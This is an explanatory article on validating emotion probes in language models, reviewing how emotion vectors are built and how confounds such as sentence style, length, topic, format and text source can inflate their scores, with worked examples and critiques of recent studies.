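# Controlling for style and verbosity when validating emotion probes in language models

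## What is an emotion probe, and what does validation have to show?

An emotion probe computes a score for an emotion, such as fear or calm, from a language model's internal computations as the model processes a text. To build one, researchers collect texts with emotion labels, record the model's internal computations on each text, and look for a pattern that goes with each label. They can then look for the same pattern when the model processes new text.

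The current reference point for this work is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by researchers at Anthropic, the model's developer. They built probes for 171 emotions and reported that the underlying patterns influence the model's behavior. They also suggested using such probes to monitor models in use, so that a strong reading for desperation or anger would trigger extra scrutiny of the output.

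A monitor like that works only if its score is accurate. Texts about frightened people differ from texts about calm people in more than fear. They may have shorter sentences, more exclamation marks or a different length, and a probe could pick up any of these. A feature that varies with the emotion in the data and can produce the same score is called a confound. Validating a probe means gathering evidence that its score follows the emotion and not the confounds, which requires knowing how the score is produced.

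### From text to a number

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the list and adds it back. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. Layers also bring in information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, so an activation reflects the preceding context as well as the token itself. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated part of the Anthropic study on Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers and 4,608 numbers in each activation.

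One can treat an activation $h$ as a point in a space with 4,608 dimensions, and a concept as a direction $v$ in that space. A linear probe measures how far the activation extends along the direction:

$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The dot in the numerator means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and the denominator is the length of $v$. This arithmetic doesn't involve emotion, so any reason to think the score measures fear comes from how the researchers chose $v$, and therefore from the texts they used.

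### How Anthropic built its emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words and 100 everyday topics, such as a neighbor who wants to install a fence or an athlete who doesn't make the team. For each pair of emotion and topic, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories of about a paragraph each, or 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, and to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting.

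They then ran the stories back through the same model and recorded the residual stream. Within each story they averaged the activations from the 50th token onward, on the reasoning that the emotional content should be apparent by then. If story $i$ has $T_i$ tokens and $h_{i,t}$ is the activation at token $t$, the story contributes

$$\bar h_i = \frac{1}{T_i - 49}\sum_{t=50}^{T_i} h_{i,t}.$$

Averaging $\bar h_i$ over the 1,200 stories for emotion $e$ gives a mean activation $\mu_e$. The emotion vector is this mean minus the average of the means for all the emotions:

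$$v_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \mu_{e'}.$$

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common across emotions, such as being English prose by the same writer. It also largely removes topic, because each of the 100 topics appears equally often under every emotion. This leaves whatever differs, on average, between the stories for one emotion and the stories for the rest.

The researchers also removed some components that they had estimated from emotionally neutral dialogues, and for most analyses they used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. "Emotion probe" is their name for the vector when they use it to score activations, with the formula for $s$ above. (Some of their results use cosine similarity instead, which divides by the length of $h$ as well.)

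The model that writes the stories need not be the model under study. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set of 205,200 stories and ran them through Gemma. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a paper on simulated legal testimony, uses the same method on a smaller scale. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 125 stories for each of 23 emotions, and the probed model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper also starts averaging at token 50, but for a different reason, which is to reduce the influence of tokens from the prompt format.

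To check that their stories showed the labeled emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues read ten stories for each of thirty emotions. Hollowell checked a sample of 300 from his own set and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion and none used the forbidden word. He was the only coder, so there is no measure of agreement, but the pass rate is high enough that mislabeled stories are probably not the main worry. This kind of check does not test what else the stories for each emotion have in common.

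### Trained classifiers, and the gap between a label and a state

A common alternative is to train a classifier. Logistic regression, in its two-label form, converts an activation into a probability,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

and a fitting procedure adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. With more than two emotions there is a set of weights for each. This is still a linear probe, since the score depends on $w \cdot h$, but the direction comes about differently. An emotion vector is a difference between averages, and no step in its construction asks how well it separates one emotion from another. Fitting a classifier is a search for whatever separates them best, and the search can settle on a faint regularity in the wording if that regularity happens to predict the label.

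Sofroniew and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they looked for a probe that would track a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not the speaker showed it. They generated five kinds of transcripts, each opening with a description of how a character feels. The character then expresses the emotion, hides it, chats about a neutral topic, writes a story about people with other feelings, or discusses someone else's feelings. They trained a logistic-regression classifier to identify the character's emotion from 15 options, so chance accuracy was 6.7%. On a held-out tenth of the data, its accuracy was 71% for expressed emotion, 76% for hidden emotion, 39% for the neutral topic, 76% for story writing and 83% for discussing someone else's feelings.

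Those figures alone are not enough to show that the classifier detects inner emotional states. When the researchers ran it over a large collection of natural documents, the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content, and scores were very low overall. They concluded that the probe may have overfit to quirks of its training data.

The classifier's 39% accuracy on the neutral-topic transcripts was roughly half its accuracy in the other four conditions. For the neutral-topic transcripts, the researchers took existing, emotionally neutral dialogues and generated only the opening description. In the other conditions, a model wrote the character's lines with the emotion label in its instructions, so the label could have affected the wording even where the character was supposed to conceal the feeling. The gap is what one would expect if much of the classifier's success came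 from the wording, but the comparison isn't controlled, since a feeling may matter less to a conversation about something else. In all five conditions, the generation prompt also called for an opening description that gave the character's emotion, so even success that didn't depend on cues in the dialogue could reflect only recall of a word from earlier in the context.

Decoding a label means using activations to predict which label the researchers gave a text. To measure a state, a probe's score must rise and fall with that state, even in texts without the features that usually accompany the label. The classifier predicted the labels well, but there is little sign that its score tracked the state.

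### What the score could be a score of

"State" is also ambiguous, because an emotion score could reflect at least three things. The first is an emotion concept in use, meaning that the model is drawing on its representation of, say, fear to process the current passage or predict the next words. The second is an emotion expressed in the text, as when a character shouts or weeps. The third is a lasting state of a character, such as grief that persists while the character talks about the weather.

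In one of the Anthropic dialogues, Cameron has lost a promotion and is privately desperate, but discusses the news calmly with a colleague. The text expresses calm, while the character's lasting state is desperation. At a given token, the model could be using the concept of calm, the concept of desperation, or both.

Sofroniew and colleagues interpret their story-based vectors as representing the emotion concept in use at each point in the text. They wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the likely emotion of the reply, then scored the last token of the user's message and the last token before the reply. The scores at these two positions were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11). Scores just before the reply correlated at 0.87 with the average scores over the reply itself, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. Eight prompts is a small set,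 but the result fits a probe that tracks the emotion relevant to the upcoming text, and fits poorly with one that only reflects the emotion already expressed. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), gives the example that when Claude writes a story, the vectors temporarily track the character's emotions.

The researchers found no good evidence of a lasting emotional state. When they computed vectors for the hidden emotion in dialogues like Cameron's, these had very little similarity to the story-based vectors for the same emotions. The "anger" vector was active when people said that they were not angry, or that everything was okay, in situations where they might well have been angry. The researchers renamed these "emotion deflection" vectors. The label had been the character's hidden anger, but the vector corresponded more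 closely to the act of not showing it. They don't rule out that a model tracks lasting states in a form their methods miss, for instance by looking up the emotion in the earlier context when it becomes relevant.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that the Anthropic researchers' emotion vectors are better described as semantic representations of emotion concepts than as the states those concepts refer to. They say a human emotion reorganizes attention, the speed of decisions and motivation, and they see no such reorganization in the Anthropic results. They object to the phrase "functional emotions", which the Anthropic researchers use for the influence of these representations on behavior. The two groups hold similar views on what the vectors represent, and an emotion concept in use is the most defensible target for a story-based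 probe.

Even a perfectly validated emotion probe would not settle whether a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues state that their findings do not imply subjective experience.

### Why held-out stories cannot decide

The usual first test of a probe is to build it on some of the labeled texts and use it to score the rest. A standard summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example, say a fear story, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

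Suppose that 90% of the fear stories in a collection have short sentences, only 10% of the calm stories do, and a probe detects nothing but short sentences. A random fear story outranks a random calm story with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They tie with probability 0.18, which adds 0.09. The probe's AUROC is therefore 0.90, even though it doesn't detect fear. Testing it on held-out stories gives about the same score, because those stories come from the same writer and prompt and follow the same pattern. Held-out testing does guard against a probe that has merely memorized particular stories. But if emotion and sentence length go together throughout the collection, a high score is equally consistent with a probe that detects fear and one that detects sentence length, and adding more stories of the same kind only makes the score more precise.

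The Anthropic stories do have patterns of this kind. Three of the five published samples for "calm" describe something as "steady". In two of the five for "nervous", a character wipes sweaty palms on their jeans, and the same gesture appears in a sample for "guilty". Whether such details are confounds depends on what the probe is meant to measure. Sweaty palms are part of how a text expresses nervousness, so they aren't a confound for a probe of expressed emotion. A probe meant to measure a concept in use should also work on nervous characters who don't make this gesture, since it is only one cue among many.

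Sofroniew and colleagues report that confounds unrelated to emotion could sometimes influence activation along their vectors, so they removed the neutral components. They also checked the vectors against the original stories and found the strongest activation mostly on the parts that convey the emotion, which is evidence against the vectors responding to the prose as a whole. Even so, they describe the vectors as "likely still afflicted by some dataset confounds".

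Later work suggests that the caution was warranted. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) built vectors for two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, from two sets of stories, one written by each model. They then measured the correlation between the second main axis of variation among the vectors and human ratings of arousal, the intensity of an emotion. The correlation peaked at 0.45 in one model and 0.41 in the other with the Gemma-written stories, but at 0.17 and 0.21 with the Apertus-written stories. The emotion words and the models reading the stories were the same, so part of what the vectors seemed to show about emotion depended on which model wrote the stories. Hollowell accordingly limits his results to how Gemma represents emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction.

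Validating a probe therefore requires naming the target state, then finding or writing texts in which that state appears without its usual features, or the features appear without the state. Examples are fear described in long, even sentences and agitated prose about nothing frightening. If the probe's score follows the emotion in such texts, the confound becomes a less likely explanation for the 0.90. If the score follows the sentence style instead, the 0.90 reflected style rather than fear.

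## How do style and length get into a probe's score?

The subtraction that produces an emotion vector can't separate differences that come from the emotion from differences that come from the wording.

### Style in the vector

Here is an invented example. Suppose that activations have only two dimensions, one for desperation and one for clipped prose. The desperate stories average 1 on the desperation axis and 0.8 on the clipped-prose axis, and the other stories average 0 on both. The emotion vector is then $v = (1, 0.8)$, with length $\sqrt{1.64} \approx 1.28$, and a text with desperation $d$ and clipped prose $c$ gets the score

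$$s = \frac{d + 0.8c}{1.28}.$$

An average desperate story scores 1.28 and an average story from the rest scores 0, so the probe looks good on texts like these. But it can misrank texts that break the pattern. Assembly instructions in short, blunt sentences might lie at (0, 1), with no desperation, and score 0.62. A desperate letter in long, flowing sentences might lie at (1, −0.5) and score 0.47, so the probe would rank the instructions as more desperate than the letter.

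A trained classifier can do better or worse than this. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that a difference of means ignores how much the texts vary within each class. They compare it with the Fisher discriminant, a standard direction for separating two classes, which takes that variation into account:

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

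where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the class averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes. Logistic regression aims at the same direction under idealized conditions.

In the invented example, suppose desperation has a variance of 1 within each class and the two axes vary independently. If clipped prose has a variance of 4 within each class, the direction becomes (1, 0.2). The instructions now score 0.20 and the letter 0.88, so the letter correctly scores higher. If the variance of clipped prose is only 0.25, the direction becomes (1, 3.2), and the instructions score 0.95 and the letter −0.18. The classifier relies most on style when style is the more consistent cue, as it may well be in thousands of stories that one model writes to one prompt.

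The emotion vectors published by Sofroniew and colleagues may partly encode punctuation. They computed which output tokens each vector makes more or less likely. Two of the five tokens that the "sad" vector lowers most are an exclamation mark and an exclamation mark followed by a closing quotation mark. Sad prose probably has fewer exclamation marks, so this could be a legitimate part of how sadness is expressed in text, but a change in punctuation alone might still move the score.

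### Length and the choice of reading

Length can affect the score when researchers combine a probe's token scores into one score per text. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a text has an emotional passage of 30 tokens that each score 2, and that every other token scores 0. If the scores are averaged over 50 tokens, the text scores 60/50 = 1.2. If the same passage is in a longer text and the scores are averaged over 250 tokens, the text scores 60/250 = 0.24. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would catch the passage in the short text and miss it in the long one.

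Adding up the token scores avoids the dilution, since the sum is 60 in both texts. But token scores rarely center on exactly zero. With a constant offset of 0.1 per token, the sums become 65 and 85, and a neutral text of 700 tokens scores 70, more than the short emotional text.

Taking the maximum also avoids the dilution, because the highest token score is 2 however long the text is. But a longer text has more chances of a stray high score. If each neutral token independently has a 1% chance of scoring above 2, a neutral text of 50 tokens has about a 40% chance of containing at least one such token, and a neutral text of 250 tokens has about a 92% chance. The scores of neighboring tokens are not independent, so the real rise would be less steep.

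Many classifiers read only the last token, on the assumption that attention has carried the relevant information forward to it. This avoids pooling, but the last token's activation can still contain the length. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on getting models to follow length instructions, fitted a regression to predict the length of Qwen2.5-7B's responses from its activations. At the last token, the length could be recovered from shallow layers. If one emotion's texts run longer than another's, a last-token classifier could use length to tell them apart.

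Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured this dilution in very long prompts. They trained probes on short prompts to flag harmful requests, then tested them on harmful requests surrounded by large amounts of code. A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 13.7% of the harmful requests in short prompts and 99.1% in long ones. A probe trained the same way but scored by the maximum of a running average missed only 1.7% of the long harmful prompts, but it raised false alarms on 13.6% of the long harmless prompts, compared with 1.0% of the short ones. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, so the effect on paragraph-length stories would be much milder.

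Some methods fall between averaging all the token scores and taking the highest one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes one that averages scores within a sliding window and then takes the highest window average, and another that weights each token by its own score. Weighting can also fail. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), a softmax weighting, which favors high-scoring tokens exponentially, often concentrated on a single token, while a plain average did poorly.

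The most accurate reading depends on the concept. Sadeghi and Becker compared readings for sentiment in Yelp reviews, their closest concept to emotion. Averaging gave a slightly higher AUROC than the last token in all three models they studied, by 0.006 to 0.015, but none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The maximum was worse by 0.043 to 0.078. They had fitted the direction at the last token and then applied it to every token, so the loss may come from that mismatch rather than from the maximum itself. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, while taking the maximum of each activation entry before scoring worked best for social and governance content. None of these comparisons measures how much a score depends on length, which requires varying the length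 while keeping the emotional content the same.

### Topic, format, position and the writer's habits

Topic can get into a probe's score in the same way as clipped prose. Texts about fear mention illness and crime more often than texts about joy do, so a vector built from them would partly represent those subjects. Using the same topics for every emotion, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, removes most of this effect. But an emotion also changes what happens in a story. A desperate story on a given topic is more likely to involve money trouble, and "bankrupt" is one of the tokens that their "desperate" vector raises most.

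Shared subject matter can also make a probe seem more general than it is. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports the accuracy of grammaticality probes for every pairing of 40 datasets. Accuracy correlated with the datasets' similarity in sentence length and vocabulary, at least for probes that read the critical part of the sentence or its end. Some of the apparent generalization could therefore come from these surface similarities.

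The clearest recent evidence on format comes from a different kind of probe, meant to detect whether a model treats a prompt as a test or as real use. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a classifier on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from user messages to a chatbot, with the lengths matched. Devbunova then had a model rewrite the user messages in benchmark layouts, such as a question with four answer options, and the classifier labeled 94.5% of them as tests. It labeled none of the conversational test items as tests. Rewriting the user messages in an academic tone without changing the layout had almost no effect, so the classifier depended on layout rather than tone.

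Devbunova also trained a classifier on all four combinations of purpose and layout, and the error on the rewritten messages fell to 7.2%. This suggests that the activations contain information about more than format. But every real-use item came from one collection of user chats, and the test items came from the same sources as the training items, so the new classifier could have learned to recognize the collection.

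Format also affects emotion probes. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained classifiers to identify emotions in Reddit-style comments. Wrapping the same comments in the model's chat template raised accuracy in all seven models they tried, including from 76.5% to 80.6% in Qwen3-8B. Their classifiers read the last token, and the template changes which token that is.

Token position is easy to overlook because it changes with length. Suppose a probe is built by averaging each story's activations from token 50 to the end. The average position of the pooled tokens is then 100 in a 150-token story and 150 in a 250-token story. If the sad stories are longer, the "sad" vector will include whatever usually changes in activations between those positions, even if every token is equally sad.

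A probe's accuracy can also change with position in the text. Zhang and Zhong trained a probe to recover the emotion of a user's message from activations at different points in the model's reply. Accuracy fell as the reply went on, and fell faster for joy and surprise than for anger and fear. They suggest that the model keeps up a calming or sympathetic tone for longer after a negative message. If so, the probe may be detecting the tone of the reply as much as any trace of the user's emotion.

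The habits of the writer model are the hardest to list in advance, since nobody chose them. The sweaty palms in Claude's stories about nervousness are an example. In Devbunova's experiment, the rewriting model, DeepSeek-V3, sometimes filled in an answer without being asked when it turned a message into a benchmark question. The classifier labeled 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94–95% afterward. Testing on texts from a different writer is the most direct way to look for such effects.

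### Could the source of a text reveal its emotion?

Several of these routes can combine in one corpus, as in Zhang and Zhong's set of roughly 400,000 short texts. They started with 300,000 English comments from Reddit and had Qwen3-32B label each one as neutral or as one of six emotions. Many were labeled neutral, so they had the same model rewrite neutral comments to convey an assigned emotion and then label the results again. They also had it write about 60,000 new posts in the style of real examples.

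These sources did not contribute equally to every emotion, so a probe could use the source to guess the label. The percentages below follow from the counts that Zhang and Zhong report.

| Label | Natural comments | Rewritten by Qwen | Composed by Qwen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 82% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Joy | 61% | 25% | 13% |
| Anger | 58% | 25% | 17% |
| Sadness | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Disgust | 38% | 39% | 23% |
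| Surprise | 25% | 46% | 29% |
| Fear | 23% | 49% | 28% |

(The three counts for sadness add up to 49,114 rather than the printed total of 49,914, and the percentages use the sum.)

A detector that perfectly identified Qwen's involvement, but used no information about emotion, would flag 77% of the fear texts and 18% of the neutral ones, for an AUROC of about 0.80 for fear against neutral. For anger against joy, its AUROC would be 0.52, barely better than chance. Zhang and Zhong balanced the number of texts per emotion by duplicating some and dropping others at random, but that leaves the mix of sources within each emotion roughly unchanged.

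However, the source of a text can't explain most of Zhang and Zhong's results. With seven equally common labels, someone who knew only the source would do best to answer "neutral" for natural comments, "fear" for rewrites and "surprise" for new posts. They would be right about 23% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. The final-layer probes reached 72–81% on texts in the chat template. The problem is more serious for a monitor that looks for fear in mostly neutral text, because the source is most informative for telling fear from neutral.

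Length also differs by emotion, with a median of 12 words for surprise and 27 for sadness. The rewrites tend to be longer than the natural comments because Qwen often adds descriptive language. All the labels came from Qwen3-32B, and Zhang and Zhong acknowledge that using one model family to write, label and evaluate risks circularity. The labels also contain mistakes. For example, the paper prints the text "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" with the label "sadness".

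Training and testing on the natural comments alone would be a simple way to remove the source as an explanation. Even fear, the scarcest label among them, has 6,794 comments. The differences in length and topic would remain, and the labels would still come from Qwen.

### How to detect a confound

An easy check is to train a small classifier to predict the emotion labels from only the token count, the average sentence length and the number of each punctuation mark, without the language model's activations. If it predicts the labels well, length and punctuation vary with emotion in the data. On the earlier fear and calm stories, this classifier would match the probe's AUROC of 0.90.

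A bag-of-words classifier counts how often each word appears and ignores the order. It can detect differences in vocabulary, including those due to topic or a writer's favorite words, and a version that counts short phrases can also detect stock expressions. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple classifier using word and phrase counts usually detected harmful prompts with over 95% accuracy on data like its training data, close to the accuracy of probes.

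A bag-of-words baseline can score well without indicating a confound, because words like "sobbing" may be part of expressing sadness, as sweaty palms are part of nervousness. Texts without emotion words can help separate the effect of the word from that of the situation. When a baseline built on clearly irrelevant features scores well, it shows only that the probe could have used those features. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the dataset can't be used to determine whether the probe measures emotion. A poor baseline score is evidence only that the probe doesn't rely on the features the baseline included.

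An untrained network is another baseline. SimpleStories replaced a model's learned weights with random ones and trained probes on its activations. The probes still beat chance at predicting the stories' labels, but did far worse than probes on the trained model. A network with random weights hasn't learned anything about language, so these probes' success comes from the input text and their own training.

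Zhang and Zhong used a weaker baseline, a probe on the last token before the model had processed it, and its accuracy was at chance. But one unprocessed token contains almost nothing about the length or vocabulary of the whole text, so this result doesn't rule out that those features predict emotion.

Researchers can also check whether the probe's score still follows the emotion once length is held fixed. A partial correlation does this. If $x$ is the probe's score, $y$ is a human rating of the emotion and $z$ is the length of the text, it is

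$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the score and the rating correlate at 0.6, and each correlates with length at 0.7. The partial correlation controlling for length is then (0.6 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.22, so most of the apparent agreement came from length.

The same adjustment can also show that a probe is better than its raw score suggests. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) used probes to estimate how many propositions a sentence contains from sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole sentences. The number of tokens alone had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the reference counts, higher than two of the three probes, so those two seemed worthless in the raw comparison. With length held fixed, the probes still had correlations of 0.40 to 0.49, so they were detecting something other than length.

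Partial correlation removes only the straight-line relationship between the probe's score and length. It may also remove some real emotion if stronger feelings take more words to describe. Comparing texts of equal length avoids assuming a straight line.

Control tasks address a different worry, that a flexible classifier might succeed by memorizing. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced them in 2019. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Bin Ather et al., 2026) describes their purpose as separating encoded information from the capacity of the probe. Researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels. In the original word-level version, each word gets one random label wherever it appears, so a probe can label the words in new sentences correctly only if it has memorized which label goes with which word. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real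 ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the model.

This matters for linear probes as well as larger ones. A linear classifier on Gemma 2 27B has 4,608 weights and an offset, so it can generally fit any labeling of up to 4,609 texts. Perfect accuracy on a training set of that size would not be evidence that the probe detects emotion.

A control task can't reveal a confound, because randomizing the labels breaks their connection to everything else, including sentence length. For example, a probe that detects only short sentences scores 0.90 on the fear and calm stories with the real labels and about 0.5 with random labels. A good probe should show a large gap like this, but this probe shows it without detecting fear.

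## Does the probe respond to emotion words or to the situation described?

Texts about grief often contain words like "grief" or "devastated", so vocabulary is the most direct way for wording to affect an emotion probe's score. A probe that responds only to such words could do well on many labeled texts. But it would miss the grief of a person who describes an empty house without naming a feeling, and it would falsely detect emotion in a dictionary entry for "despair".

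Researchers can ban emotion words from the texts they use to build the vector, as in the Anthropic stories and those in *Reading Between The Lines*, but this leaves in related words like "tears" and "funeral". Hollowell repeated his analysis of Gemma at the embedding layer, where a token has the same vector in every context. The main axis of pleasantness correlated with human ratings at 0.48 there and at 0.72 at layer 31. For arousal, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.67. Vocabulary without context could therefore supply much of the structure for pleasantness, but little of it for arousal.

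Hollowell also ran the vectors over natural documents and looked for the token that scored highest. When a document contained the vector's own emotion word, that word scored highest only 6.1% of the time. This is evidence that the vectors don't simply detect words, but attention can carry information from "terrified" to later tokens, so a peak elsewhere may still come from the word. At least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content of their own. Texts that convey an emotion without naming it would provide a more direct test.

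### Keeman's keyword-free vignettes

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, ran this test on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The keyword-rich set had 80 texts from crowd-enVENT, a crowdsourced collection, with ten for each of eight emotions (ecstasy, admiration, terror, amazement, grief, loathing, rage and vigilance). The keyword-free set had 96 short vignettes, four for each emotion in each of three topic areas. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote them for the study without emotion words or descriptions of inner states. One grief vignette describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, a man's photo and a small urn. Another 96 neutral texts covered the same topic areas.

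Keeman put each text into a prompt that asked for the emotion and recorded activations at the colon after "Answer". He then trained some logistic-regression probes to tell emotional vignettes from neutral texts and others to sort emotional texts into the eight categories. Two worked examples containing emotion words came before every text. When Keeman removed these examples in Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, the results barely changed, so the examples were probably not the source of the signal.

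For emotional against neutral text, the AUROC was 1.000 in every model (one table gives 0.999 for the instruction-tuned Gemma). The probes reached this ceiling within the first 9–38% of the layers. The eight-way results were more varied:

| Model | Keyword texts | Vignettes | Trained on keyword texts, tested on vignettes | Trained on vignettes, tested on keyword texts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
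| Llama-3.2-1B base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
| Gemma-2-9B base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

(Keeman gives chance as 12.5%, but that is chance accuracy. Chance AUROC is still 0.5 when one averages over eight emotions.)

The second column is the most informative. These probes ranked the emotions well in texts with no emotion words, so detecting such words can't fully explain their success. This conclusion doesn't depend on comparing the two sets of texts.

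Keeman also proposes two separate mechanisms. "Affect reception" detects that something emotional is happening and does not need keywords. "Emotion categorization" identifies which emotion it is and relies partly on keywords, which would explain the 1–7% drop between the first two columns. The evidence for separate mechanisms is weaker. Choosing among eight emotions is harder than telling emotional text from neutral text, so a single mechanism could also produce a perfect score on the easier task and an imperfect one on the harder task.

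Keeman also offers causal evidence from activation patching, in which he copied activations from keyword texts into the model's processing of vignettes. Patching succeeded 100% of the time when the two texts had different emotions (17 pairs) and 75–87.5% of the time when they had the same one (8 pairs at the best layer). He concludes that the patch carries a general signal of emotional importance, which helps the model categorize the vignette correctly. But he defines success as the model's prediction shifting toward the keyword text's emotion. Under that definition, 100% success with different emotions would mean that the patch carries the specific emotion, contradicting his conclusion. The result is hard to use as support for two mechanisms until the scoring is clearer.

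### What else changed besides the keywords

The drop of 1–7% does not isolate the effect of removing keywords, because the two sets also differ in other ways. Crowd workers wrote the keyword-rich texts, and a psychologist wrote the vignettes. The vignettes are in the third person, while Keeman's examples of keyword-rich text include first-person phrases like "I was devastated". The vignettes average about 116 words, and Keeman doesn't report matching the keyword-rich texts to that length. He spread each emotion in the vignettes over three topic areas but did not control topic in the keyword-rich texts, so part of the drop could come from losing topic cues.

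The sets appear to differ substantially in the activations they produce. Keeman computed silhouette scores, which are higher when items are close to their own group and far from other groups. In four of the six models, the texts clustered more by set than by emotion. In Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, the scores were 0.129 for set and 0.040 for emotion.

The 1–7% figure also comes from comparing probes that Keeman trained separately on each set. The third column of the table comes closer to showing how a probe built from keyword-rich text performs without keywords. The AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.809 in the weakest model and from 1.000 to between 0.921 and 0.943 in the four larger ones. Those drops reflect the change of author and source as well as the loss of keywords. Adding only a sentence that names the emotion to each vignette would isolate the effect of keywords much better.

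The perfect scores for emotional against neutral text also don't show which feature the probe used, because any feature that fully separates the two groups would produce the same 1.000. Keeman acknowledges that his emotional vignettes are rich in sensory detail, while the neutral texts are flatter and more procedural. A probe that detected only vivid writing could therefore score 1.000.

One test used 24 vivid neutral narratives about subjects such as watchmaking, tidal flats and canal locks. They averaged 104.5 words, close to the length of the emotional vignettes. At layer 10 of Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, a probe trained on all of the vignettes and neutral texts gave the narratives an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes. The highest score among the 24 narratives was 0.34, for a description of a salt flat.

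The 0.04 is good evidence that vivid writing alone does not trigger the probe, at least in this model. The 0.999 is less informative because the probe was trained on those vignettes. The two kinds of text also differ greatly, because Keeman excluded human stakes, relationships, urgency and physical danger from the vivid narratives. The probe could be detecting any of these. Detecting high stakes would not be the same as detecting fear, even if stakes and danger are what make a situation emotional.

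Keeman reports that the vivid narratives scored 0.32 on average at layer 0. He takes this as the score from vocabulary alone, which later layers correct. But if layer 0 means the token embeddings, scores at the colon after "Answer" could not differ between texts, because that colon has the same embedding in every prompt. Some scores did differ, and it is unclear why.

Topic could still explain the eight-way scores on the vignettes. Keeman split the texts at random within each emotion to train and test the probes, so when a grief vignette was held out, the training data usually contained other grief vignettes from the same topic area. Holding out a whole topic area at a time would be a stricter test. Keeman also checked whether vignettes with the same emotion but different topics had more similar activations than vignettes with different emotions. None of the 48 tests was significant after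 correction for multiple comparisons, but he estimates they had only a 20–40% chance of detecting effects of the size he observed, so the result is weak evidence either way.

One person wrote all the vignettes and neutral texts, and no independent panel checked which emotions they convey. The probe could distinguish the texts by any habits of that writer that differ between rage and grief, or between emotional and neutral writing.

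### AIPsy-Affect and what its pairs match

Keeman (2026) later released *AIPsy-Affect*, a larger collection of 480 texts that addresses some of these problems. It contains 192 emotional vignettes without keywords, 192 neutral texts that each match one vignette, 48 vignettes of moderate intensity and 48 vivid neutral narratives. The main vignettes cover the same eight emotions in six topic areas, such as financial betrayal and medical failure. The paper reports no new probe results.

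Keeman argues that prior studies, including the Anthropic one, used texts that mark the emotion with emotion words. That isn't accurate for the Anthropic stories, where such words were banned. But many other studies do use text with many emotion words, and few resources have matched neutral versions.

Each neutral text keeps the topic area, characters, objects, setting, approximate word count and sentence structure of the emotional text it is paired with, but Keeman replaces the threat, loss or wrongdoing with something routine. In his example, a man finds that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother signed for the withdrawals. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by four percent and his brother co-signed the original account. Keeman counts 82 words in the first and 81 in the second.

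The two versions match less closely in sentence structure than in length. The rage version has eight sentences, including one of two words and three five-word sentences at the end. The neutral version has six and ends with a 24-word sentence. Sentences average about ten words in the rage version and thirteen in the neutral one. This is only one pair, but the rage version has the same clipped prose that could distort a probe's readings in the earlier desperation example, so researchers should measure sentence length across all 192 pairs before treating it as controlled.

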